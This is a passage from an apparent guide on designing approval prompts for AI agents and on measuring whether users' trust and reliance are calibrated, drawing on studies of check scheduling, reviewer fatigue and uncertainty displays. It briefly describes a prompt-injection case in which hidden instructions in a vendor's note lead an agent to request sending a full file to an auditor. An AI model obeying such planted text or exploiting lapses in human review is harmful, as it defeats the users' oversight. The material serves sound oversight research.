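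Asking about every action might even let more harm through than asking about only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The requests came from a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents. When the software sent every request to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions went ahead, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of requests. No people took part and the result follows from the assumed fatigue, so 64% should not be used as a target. But if reviewers do tire, asking them about fewer actions can be safer, even when there is no need to save their time.

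### Scheduling checks to save time

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as one of scheduling. An agent carries out a task of N steps, and the system decides which steps to pause after to ask the user whether the work so far is right. The user always checks the work at the end. Earlier checks take time, but they let the user catch an error before the agent builds on it.

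The model describes what users do at a check:

- **Confirm:** they compare the current state with what it should be.
- **Diagnose:** if something is wrong, they return to the last confirmed step and inspect the later ones in order until they find the first mistake.
- **Correct:** they tell the agent how to fix it.
- **Redo:** the agent repeats the wrong step and everything after it.

Let C be the time to confirm, D the time to inspect one step, K the time to correct a mistake and R the time to redo one step. T(i, j) is the expected time still needed if the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. V(i) is the smallest such time over all possible next checks. Then:

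T(i, j) = C + P(no error from i+1 to j) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)D + K + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. The user always spends time confirming. If the steps are all correct, the task continues from step j. If not, the user inspects the steps up to the first wrong one and corrects it. The agent then redoes the work from there to j, and the task resumes from the last good step. Since V(N) is zero, a program can find the best schedule by working backwards from the end. Zhou and colleagues also let accuracy and times differ from step to step.

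Several assumptions simplify the calculation:

- Every state is clearly right or wrong.
- Once the agent makes a mistake, every later state is wrong until the user steps in.
- The user doesn't know the task well enough to jump straight to the mistake.
- A check always detects an error, so steps that pass need no further inspection.

The second is too pessimistic for many agents. In the recorded runs Duan and colleagues examined, agents recovered from 52% of their errors without help.

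### A two-step task by hand

Suppose a task has two steps, each with accuracy p. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take 1 unit of time, and correcting takes none. The first attempt at each step takes the same time under any schedule, so the calculation leaves it out.

Start with a single step at 90% accuracy, and call its expected cost x. The user confirms it for 1 unit. One time in ten it is wrong, which adds 1 unit of inspection, 1 of redoing and another round at cost x:

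x = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + x), so x = 1.2 / 0.9 = 1.33

Checking after each step means going through this twice, for a total of 2.67 units.

Now suppose the user checks only at the end, at expected cost y. There is a 10% chance that the first step is wrong. The user then inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the whole check starts again. There is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that only the second step is wrong. The user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and a single-step check remains:

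y = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + y) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so y = 1.69 / 0.9 = 1.88

Checking at the end is cheaper here, but the order reverses for a less accurate agent:

| Accuracy per step | Check only at the end | Check each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 61.8% | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 50% | 8.50 | 8.00 |

At accuracy p, the cost is (7 − 5p − p²) / p for asking at the end and (6 − 4p) / p for asking at each step. The two are equal when p² + p = 1, or at about 62% accuracy. These figures assume that the system keeps the same schedule after an error. If it may switch to the lower-cost schedule, as the recursion allows, the 8.50 falls to 8.25, but the crossover does not change.

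Intermediate checks remain useful at much higher accuracies in longer tasks than in shorter ones. In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, Zhou and colleagues found that when accuracy was 70% or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly above 80% accuracy, and at 99% only the final check remained.

### What people did with the checks

The pattern of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing comes from a small formative study, done to inform a design. Eight people each used real agents for five tasks: planning travel, filling a shopping cart, processing invoices, editing an image and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction. Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end.

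In the most common error, the agent listed one action but executed a different one. In one case, the list gave 4 July as the start of a trip, while the screenshot showed 9 July. Anyone who checked only the list would have confirmed the wrong date.

Even in this small study, detection was not perfect. In five trials, participants did not identify an error that was there. Two involved hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, all in *Overcooked*, participants saw a problem with the result but expected the agent to fix it later.

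Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people. The agents were simulated, with fixed speeds and with mistakes copied from real agents. In each of three domains, participants supervised one run with the model's intermediate checks and one with a check only at the end. Both runs had an error in the same place.

| Domain | Steps | Accuracy assumed per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
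|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Intermediate checks reduced average completion time overall from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The checks reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

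Each of the compared runs contained exactly one error, so the 13.54% saving shouldn't be expected in ordinary use. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of runs would contain no errors, and extra checks would only slow those down. Other runs would contain several errors, which would probably favour the checks.

The experiment also had no group that checked at every step or at regular intervals, so it shows that some intermediate checks are better than none, but not that the model's placement is better than a simple rule. Zhou and colleagues addressed this only in simulation, where they placed checks at random, at many different frequencies, and ran each version 5,000 times. The model's schedule took slightly less time than the best random one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the right number of checks, and a developer who gets that number roughly right loses little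 by placing them crudely.

A separate model supports one refinement, which is to place most reviews near the start. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) assume that a review removes only part of the error and takes longer as the draft grows. Under those assumptions, the gaps between reviews should never shrink. If every review took equally long, the gaps would be almost equal.

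One test compared review schedules on web pages built in ten stages, with three reviews each. Pages reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74 out of 10 for quality, and those reviewed after stages 7, 8 and 9 scored 6.58. In a second test, on summaries of earlier research, early and late schedules produced nearly equal quality, but a schedule weighted towards the start required 38% less reading. Language models played both the user and the judge, and there were only ten web pages, so the tests are weak evidence about human reviewers.

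### When a check misses the error

A check that users approve without looking takes time and prevents no errors. It can also make a later repair harder. The schedule treats everything before a passed check as correct, so when the final result is wrong, the user starts looking after the last check, even though the mistake came before it.

Completion times also become misleading when users miss errors. Suppose users catch 15% of errors, close to the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, in the two-step task at 90% accuracy with one check at the end. The expected time falls from 1.88 units to about 1.12 because users rarely diagnose or redo anything, but about 17% of the finished tasks are wrong. If schedules were compared by completion time alone, inattentive users would appear more efficient. A comparison therefore needs a measured catch rate and the share of tasks that end correctly, as well as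 the time taken.

### Adding the cost of harm

Time is also the wrong measure for an action that nobody can redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest adding losses other than time to the model and making some checks mandatory when the stakes are high.

The idea of weighing a question against its consequences predates large language models. For LookOut, Horvitz reduced the comparison of expected values to two probability thresholds. The system waited below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one. Users could set both thresholds.

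For an agent that is about to act, the comparison reduces to a short rule:

ask if probability of error × avoidable loss > cost of asking

The avoidable loss is the part of a loss that asking would prevent. It excludes whatever the firm could recover later anyway, and it is smaller if the user is likely to approve the mistake.

Suppose the assistant has two steps left: paying a supplier €1,840 and entering the payment in the accounts. Each step is 98% accurate, and confirming, inspecting and redoing take 10 seconds each. By the formulas above, checking only at the end takes 11.6 seconds on average, and checking each step takes 21.2 seconds. Under the time model, the assistant should therefore pay the supplier without stopping for confirmation.

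Now suppose the bank cannot recover a payment sent to the wrong account, and the employee would notice half of these mistakes when prompted. The avoidable loss is half of €1,840, or €920, and the expected loss is 0.02 × €920, or €18.40. Ten seconds of her time cost €0.10 at €36 an hour, so the assistant should ask under the harm rule. This holds even if she would notice only 15% of wrong payments, since the expected loss would still be €5.52.

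The prompt also has to come before the payment. In the time model, checks come after a step, so even its most cautious schedule would check this payment only once the money had gone.

The same rule can also identify prompts to remove. If a reminder with the wrong date costs €4 to correct, and the other figures stay the same, the expected avoidable loss is €0.04, which is less than the €0.10 it costs to ask.

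The €0.10 estimate for the cost of asking is probably too low, because each prompt may make the user less attentive to the next. Nobody has a good estimate of what that lost attention costs. It hardly matters for the payment, where asking is worthwhile unless it costs more than €18.40, but it is a reason to ask less often about the many small actions near the threshold.

In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version of the rule on simulated tasks of 20 actions each. Their system can run an action, verify it automatically, try it in an isolated copy or ask a person, and it chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. When the system chose which actions to scrutinize by probability of error alone, 14.75% of tasks included a seriously harmful mistake, compared with 7.02% under the full rule with the same amount of computing.

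Ranking actions by probability times consequence did slightly better on harm (5.82%) but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%. All these results assume that human approval leaves only 4% of errors in place. People in the experiments caught a far smaller share of errors than that implies, so the simulation is more useful for comparing rules than for predicting harm.

Firms that cannot estimate probabilities can use a cruder rule. *Magentic-UI* (2025) instructs a model to require approval for any action that is irreversible or potentially harmful, including purchases and sent emails, and to require it when in doubt. This rule ignores how likely an error is, but that matters little for large payments, where even a tiny chance of error justifies asking.

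Any rule that checks one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note mislead the agent, which then asks to send a file called report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in that request looks forbidden, so both the rule and the user may let it pass. The paper proposes organising approval around consequences, which here would mean telling the user what information is about to leave the firm.

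### From the rule to a target share

To get a target, an analyst applies the rule to every action in a log and counts how many require a prompt. If 80 of the 2,000 actions in the invented log do, the target share is 4%, compared with the actual 20%. The analyst should also compare the actions that require a prompt with those that had one. If only 50 of the 80 had a prompt, the assistant needs to add 30 prompts and could drop 350.

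A firm can also start from the reliability it needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and answers below a threshold went to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the model and reviewer together were at least 76% reliable required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore need different targets for how often to ask for review.

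These are shares of finished reports, not of actions. Nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, so no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. GPT-5.4's threshold would stop meeting the target if reviewers were right less than 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet's would stop meeting it if they were right less than 67.7% of the time.

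### Estimating accuracy and keeping it current

All of these calculations need the probability that a step is right. It can be estimated from complete runs in which somebody has marked the first error, or by testing steps separately. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates accuracy by running the system on a random subset of steps. That suits its task, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, because the steps are very similar. An office assistant needs separate estimates for payments, messages and deletions.

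Multiplying the accuracies of separate steps can badly misestimate accuracy on a whole task. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of task segments tested one at a time. If segments failed independently, it would complete about 35% of chains of 20. It completed 72.7%, partly because the grading of chains skipped some intermediate checks. Estimates can also be too high if they assume that early accuracy will last. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Testers should therefore measure accuracy at different points in complete tasks.

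Accuracy also changes over time. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from a benchmark result and updating it with each success and failure. In its simplest form, the estimate is all successes divided by all attempts. Suppose an assistant gets 180 of 200 payments right (90%), then switches to a new model that gets 49 of the next 50 right (98%). The estimate rises only to 229/250, or 91.6%, so the system will keep asking as if it still had the old model. After an update, the old record should count for much less, or for nothing if the new model behaves very differently.

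Updating the accuracy estimate from ordinary use has a worse flaw, because an error that nobody notices is recorded as a success. If the true accuracy is 90% and users notice 15% of errors, the estimate will drift towards 98.5%. The system will then ask less often, even though its users are missing most of the mistakes. Estimates based on random audits, like those used to find unnoticed errors, avoid this problem.

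The accuracies in the 48-person experiment are probably already out of date. Zhou and colleagues checked them against benchmarks on which agents completed about 30% of multi-step tasks, and the models they mention include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. With a more accurate agent, their schedule would contain fewer checks and save less time. The argument for asking before an irreversible payment weakens much more slowly as accuracy improves. In the office example, the error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01%, or one payment in 9,200, before the prompt stopped being worthwhile.

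According to Chatrath and colleagues, a firm can recalculate from existing records if it revises only its reliability target or its estimate of what review costs, but it has to test the agent again if it changes the model, the tools or the kind of work.

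## Measuring calibrated trust

An assistant that asks less often leaves more checking to the user's judgement, so it matters more that the user's trust is calibrated, meaning high where the assistant is right and low where it is wrong. A tester can measure calibration from what the user thinks of each output or does with it.

### Trust, confidence and reliance

Much of this research builds on Lee and See (2004), who define trust in automation as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser and still decide that following the advice is best, or trust the adviser and reject one recommendation.

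Confidence, as used here, is narrower than trust, because it concerns a single answer.

| | Office example | How to record it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I can count on the assistant for invoices" | Questionnaire | Accuracy over many invoices |
| Confidence | "I'm 90% sure this total is right" | Rating after each answer | Whether that answer was right |
| Reliance | She pays without checking the total | Log or observation | Whether that answer was right |

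People's own reports are a weak guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they relied on a system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. Squaring that correlation shows that the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

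In *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026) adapted eight items from a validated questionnaire, meaning one that researchers have tested to see whether its questions measure a single, stable attitude. The items cover confidence in how the system functions, predictability, reliability, security, efficiency, suspicion, competence compared with alternatives, and help with decisions. Five experts answered them after two weeks with a tool that turns written descriptions of business processes into diagrams.

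The experts' average trust score was 48.8%, below the suggested minimum of 60%. Someone who chose the middle option for every item would score 50%, so the percentage does not show what share of the diagrams the experts trusted. Reliability got the worst rating, 1.8 out of 5, and the experts complained that the tool left out parts of long descriptions, so their low trust may have been quite accurate. Raising the score to 80% with a friendlier interface, without improving the diagrams, would have made the tool more dangerous.

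*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured how people act on right and wrong advice. It concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A questionnaire is still worth including because it can record complaints, like the one about reliability, that a log of accepted answers would not explain.

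### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Suppose the office assistant marks each of 100 invoices as ready to pay or not, and gets 80 right. After each one, the user states how likely the assistant is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses two calculations to compare such ratings with whether each answer was correct.

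For calibration error, the tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

For discrimination, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one:

discrimination = pairs in which the user was more confident in the right answer / all pairs

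Statisticians call this second measure the area under the curve, or AUC. It is 1 for a user who always rates right answers higher than wrong ones and 0.5 for a user who cannot tell them apart. The formula in Steyvers and colleagues' paper counts only pairs in which the right answer has the strictly higher rating. People tend to give round numbers, which makes ties likely, so a tester should count each tie as half a pair. Otherwise, a user who gave every answer the same rating would score 0 instead of 0.5.

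Here is how three users might rate the same 100 invoices:

| User | Ratings | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% for every invoice | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Ben | 90% for 60 invoices (51 right), 70% for 40 (29 right) | 4 points | 0.59 |
| Clara | 60% for the 80 right ones, 40% for the 20 wrong ones | 40 points | 1.00 |

Ben's calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.5, or 4 points. Of the 1,600 possible pairs, he was more confident in the right answer in 561 and equally confident in 778. Ties count as half, so his discrimination is (561 + 389) / 1,600, or about 0.59.

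Anna has no calibration error but can't tell which invoices to check. Clara could catch every mistake by checking the 20 invoices she rated at 40%, even though her percentages are badly off. Discrimination is therefore the first thing to look at when measuring whether users can find errors. Calibration error also doesn't show whether users are overconfident or underconfident, so a report should also give average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfident users.

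Steyvers and colleagues measured both in people who read answers from three language models. A model assigns each possible answer a probability that users normally don't see. The researchers compared how well these probabilities and people who had read the model's explanation could separate right answers from wrong ones. Each person judged 40 answers.

| Discrimination | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
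|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People who read the explanation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained information about likely errors that was missing from their explanations. People were little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. All three models are old, and the questions were harder than usual for them because the researchers selected questions that covered a spread of confidence levels. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. The gap may well differ in size for current models.

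### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Ratings interrupt people, and some users will not give them honestly. A tester can instead observe which answers a user accepts. Suppose the user accepts 66 of the assistant's 80 right answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| User rejects | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

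She accepts 80% of the answers and the assistant is right 80% of the time, so her trust appears perfectly calibrated. But she has accepted 70% of the errors. Someone who accepted 80 answers at random would let through 16 errors on average, only two more than she did. The two rates that matter are:

- acceptance of right answers = 66 / 80 = 82.5%
- acceptance of wrong answers = 14 / 20 = 70%

Each invoice has only two possible answers, so rejecting a right one is also a mistake. She makes 66 + 6 = 72 correct decisions, and would have made 80 by accepting everything without looking. She may still be right to look, because if "reject" only means that she opens and checks the invoice, a needless rejection takes a minute, while a false invoice could cost €1,840. The tester should therefore record what happens after a rejection. The 70% is also imprecise, since it comes from 20 errors and has a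 95% Wilson interval of 48% to 85%.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions each, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web. With no information about the model's uncertainty, they agreed with about 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. Each question had two options, so random guessing would have matched 50% of the wrong answers.

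### Answering before and after advice

These acceptance rates don't show whether the assistant misled the user or merely agreed with her. To find out, Schemmer and colleagues ask people to answer alone, show them the system's advice, and let them revise their answer. They then calculate two ratios from the cases where the person and the system disagreed:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the user switches to right advice / cases in which the user was wrong at first and the advice was right

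relative self-reliance = cases in which the user keeps a right answer / cases in which the user was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose the office employee had judged the same 100 invoices before seeing the assistant's answers:

| Her first answer | Assistant's answer | Invoices | What she did | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Kept her answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switched on 16 | 16 |
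| Right | Wrong | 10 | Kept her answer on 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Kept her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 16 / 30, or 53%, and her relative self-reliance is 6 / 10, or 60%. Of the 14 errors she accepted, only four replaced a correct answer of her own. She would have made the other ten without the assistant. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers label such cases differently. The traditional scheme counts all 14 as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave out the ten where she and the assistant were both initially wrong.

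Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a text classifier, not a language model. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the advice.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
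| Trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlighting made people more willing to switch to correct advice, though the result is borderline (p = 0.05), and it did not significantly change how often they resisted wrong advice. Their trust ratings hardly changed, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Neither group met this standard, because accuracy after advice was not significantly better than before it. The employee does not meet it either, making 60 correct decisions alone and 72 with help, while the assistant alone makes 80.

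A report should include both ratios. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance than explanations based on features of the case. Reporting only relative AI reliance would have made greater readiness to follow any advice look like better judgement.

### A benchmark for the best possible use of advice

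The employee's acceptance of 70% of the assistant's errors suggests following it less often, but doing worse than the assistant alone suggests following it more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this contradiction in published experiments. It resolves the contradiction by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are each right in each kind of case.

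They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the system. The employee disagreed with the assistant on 40 invoices and followed it on 20 of them, so her reliance level was 50%. Suppose the assistant was right in all 26 disagreements about regular suppliers, and she was right in 10 of the 14 about new suppliers. An ideal decision-maker in her place would follow the assistant on regular suppliers and keep her first answer on new ones, which gives a reliance level of 26 / 40, or 65%.

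| Way of deciding | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the assistant | 80 |
| Ideal use of both answers | 86 |
| Ideal choice of cases, but following the assistant on only 20 disagreements | 80 |
| What she did | 72 |

She falls 14 decisions short of the ideal. Six of these are reliance loss, which comes from following the assistant too rarely. The other eight are discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong invoices. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the two answers could have added, here 86 − 80 = 6 decisions, which gives 1.0 and 1.3.

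By this measure she under-relies on the assistant, even though she accepts most of its errors. Telling her that it is usually right might fix the reliance loss. Fixing the discrimination loss requires her to know where it goes wrong, and a warning beside each new supplier could help with that. The calculation can also weight decisions by money instead of counting them equally, so that paying a false invoice counts for more than delaying a genuine one.

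Guo and colleagues applied the method to earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. They followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from also considering the participants' judgements. A study like that provides little evidence about how well people combine their own judgement with advice.

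The ideal score is hard to estimate when every document is different, because a computer can "predict" perfectly which side was right by memorising the results, which makes the estimate too high. Grouping similar documents gives a lower, safer estimate. Guo and colleagues calculate both. In the invented case, the argument for trusting her own judgement about new suppliers depends entirely on 14 invoices.

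Both this method and the two ratios need the person's first answer, and asking for it may change how she responds to the assistant. Someone who has already judged an invoice has thought about it and has an answer to defend. At work, without being asked for an answer first, she might glance at the assistant's verdict and click. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the system's, and others saw the system's at once. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups, but Guo and colleagues question that conclusion because the groups had different baselines and benchmarks.

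In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants answer before they see the advice, so most of the evidence shares this weakness. A tester can check for it by showing the advice immediately to a random half of the participants. If, for example, that half accepts 70% of the errors and the half that answers first accepts 50%, then testing only people who answer first understates how often people accept errors in ordinary use.

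### Trust in an agent's plan and its results

An agent gives users more than one thing to trust, since a good plan can lead to a bad result. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked 248 people to supervise an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could correct its actions, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. The score was:

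calibrated trust = (good outputs trusted + flawed outputs distrusted) / all outputs judged

The ranges below cover the averages of the four groups. The execution figures leave out plans that users had made worse.

| Task | Agent's first plan | Calibrated trust in plan | Calibrated trust in execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0.11–0.27 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 0.11–0.21 | 0.71–0.83 |
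| Book a television repair | Flawed | 0.03–0.10 | 0.41–0.60 |
| Set an alarm | Good | 0.80–0.97 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Book flights | Good | 0.82–0.90 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 0.75–0.85 | 0.28–0.42 |

Overall, calibrated trust was 0.50 for plans and 0.64 for executions. Three of the six original plans were good, so a person who trusted every plan would also score 0.50, and most participants did roughly that. One wrote that the plans "look nice". Most participants trusted the currency plan, for example, even though it put two transactions into a single step, which meant the agent carried out only one of them unless somebody edited the plan.

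Execution needs to be scored separately from the plan. For the trip to Japan, the plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request, and people misjudged the result in most cases.

Letting people edit the plans or correct the actions did not improve calibrated trust overall. It made them less confident but no better at telling good outputs from bad ones. Editing improved the currency plan a little but damaged some of the good plans, so average plan quality fell slightly. People who knew more about automatic assistants, or who were generally more trusting, had slightly worse calibrated trust in the executions.

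The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its error rates are out of date. Even with a newer model, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality, because all three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, and all three good plans were for less risky tasks. Still, any score that combines good and flawed outputs depends on the proportion of each. If five of the six plans had been good, a user who trusted every plan would have scored 0.83.

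### Whether explanations help

Evidence from 2026 suggests that explanations make all answers more convincing rather than helping people find the flaws in wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. The explanations made people follow advice more often, but did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance.

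Length alone can have this effect. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, and a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" made them least confident. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, so the extra text raised people's confidence without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

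### Whether showing uncertainty helps

Steyvers and colleagues had more success by varying the wording. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it. They then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's hidden probability, to simulate a system that chooses its wording to fit that probability. Both calibration and discrimination improved.

However, the accuracy of people's own answers did not improve. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does little to help someone who can't find a better one. An employee who can look up the supplier's account number is better placed than these participants were.

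Villavicencio and colleagues did give people a way to check, and compared three displays of the model's uncertainty with no display. The first showed one score for the whole answer, the second showed a score for each reasoning step, and the third shaded the uncertain words.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
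| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made a significant difference to accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the model more often overall. Scores for each reasoning step discouraged checking. People who saw them clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information. The quality of the scores may partly explain these results, since models often report high confidence in wrong answers and the researchers deliberately did not select for good scores.

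People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A tester who shows people "85%" should ask them what they think it means.

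Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, such as one that gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some answers came with a confidence indicator, which was high or low regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, people rated answers marked as high confidence 0.15 points above those marked as low confidence. They also rated right answers 0.15 points above wrong ones, so the uninformative indicator affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

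Both effects were small, and they no longer mattered once people learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust then fell by an average of 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. A trust rating can depend heavily on the last answer a person could verify, so testers should record what feedback participants have had. Participants in this experiment gave their opinions of a screenshot and were not asked to act on the answer.

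Reviews of the wider literature are no more encouraging. Raees and Papangelis found positive effects of interventions in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. They list uncertainty displays among the methods that had no effect. Second opinions and methods that force people to stop and think did better.

### Tasks without one right answer

All of these measures require someone to decide whether the output was right, which may be impossible for a tactful letter or personal advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about moral advice. A tester can still measure reliance on the parts that have a right answer. When the assistant drafts a letter to a customer, for example, the tone is a matter of taste, but the discount, delivery date and customer's name can be checked. The tester can plant a wrong discount in some drafts and count how many users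 send the letter without correcting it.

Experts can grade the overall quality of an output, as He and colleagues did with plans on a scale of 1 to 5. They counted only a 5 as good, so a user who trusted a plan with one missing detail scored the same as one who trusted a plan that ignored the request. A report should state the cut-off and show whether the result changes when the cut-off moves by one grade. If the experts disagree about an output, leaving it out is fairer than calling the user's judgement wrong.

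### Systems that are rarely wrong

A strong model may make too few errors to measure. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, a tester needs about 2,000 answers to see 20 errors. Researchers usually deliberately include more wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Errors this common probably make people more alert than they would be with a system that rarely fails.

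Even if users behaved the same way with a more accurate system, the results would differ. Suppose they accept 83% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones, as in the medical experiment, but the system is 99% accurate. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject about 168 right ones and 5 wrong ones, or roughly 35 needless rejections for every useful one. To make no more needless rejections than useful ones, they would have to reject fewer than 0.5% of the right answers. With a system this accurate, users do better to check a few important answers against an outside source than to reject every answer that looks odd.

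As in tests of approval prompts, showing each person a single planted error and recruiting more people is more realistic. If 200 employees each see 100 answers, one of which is wrong, the tester gets 200 decisions about wrong answers. Calibration error helps little here, because a user who reports 99% confidence in every answer scores almost perfectly but never finds the mistake.

### When the model changes

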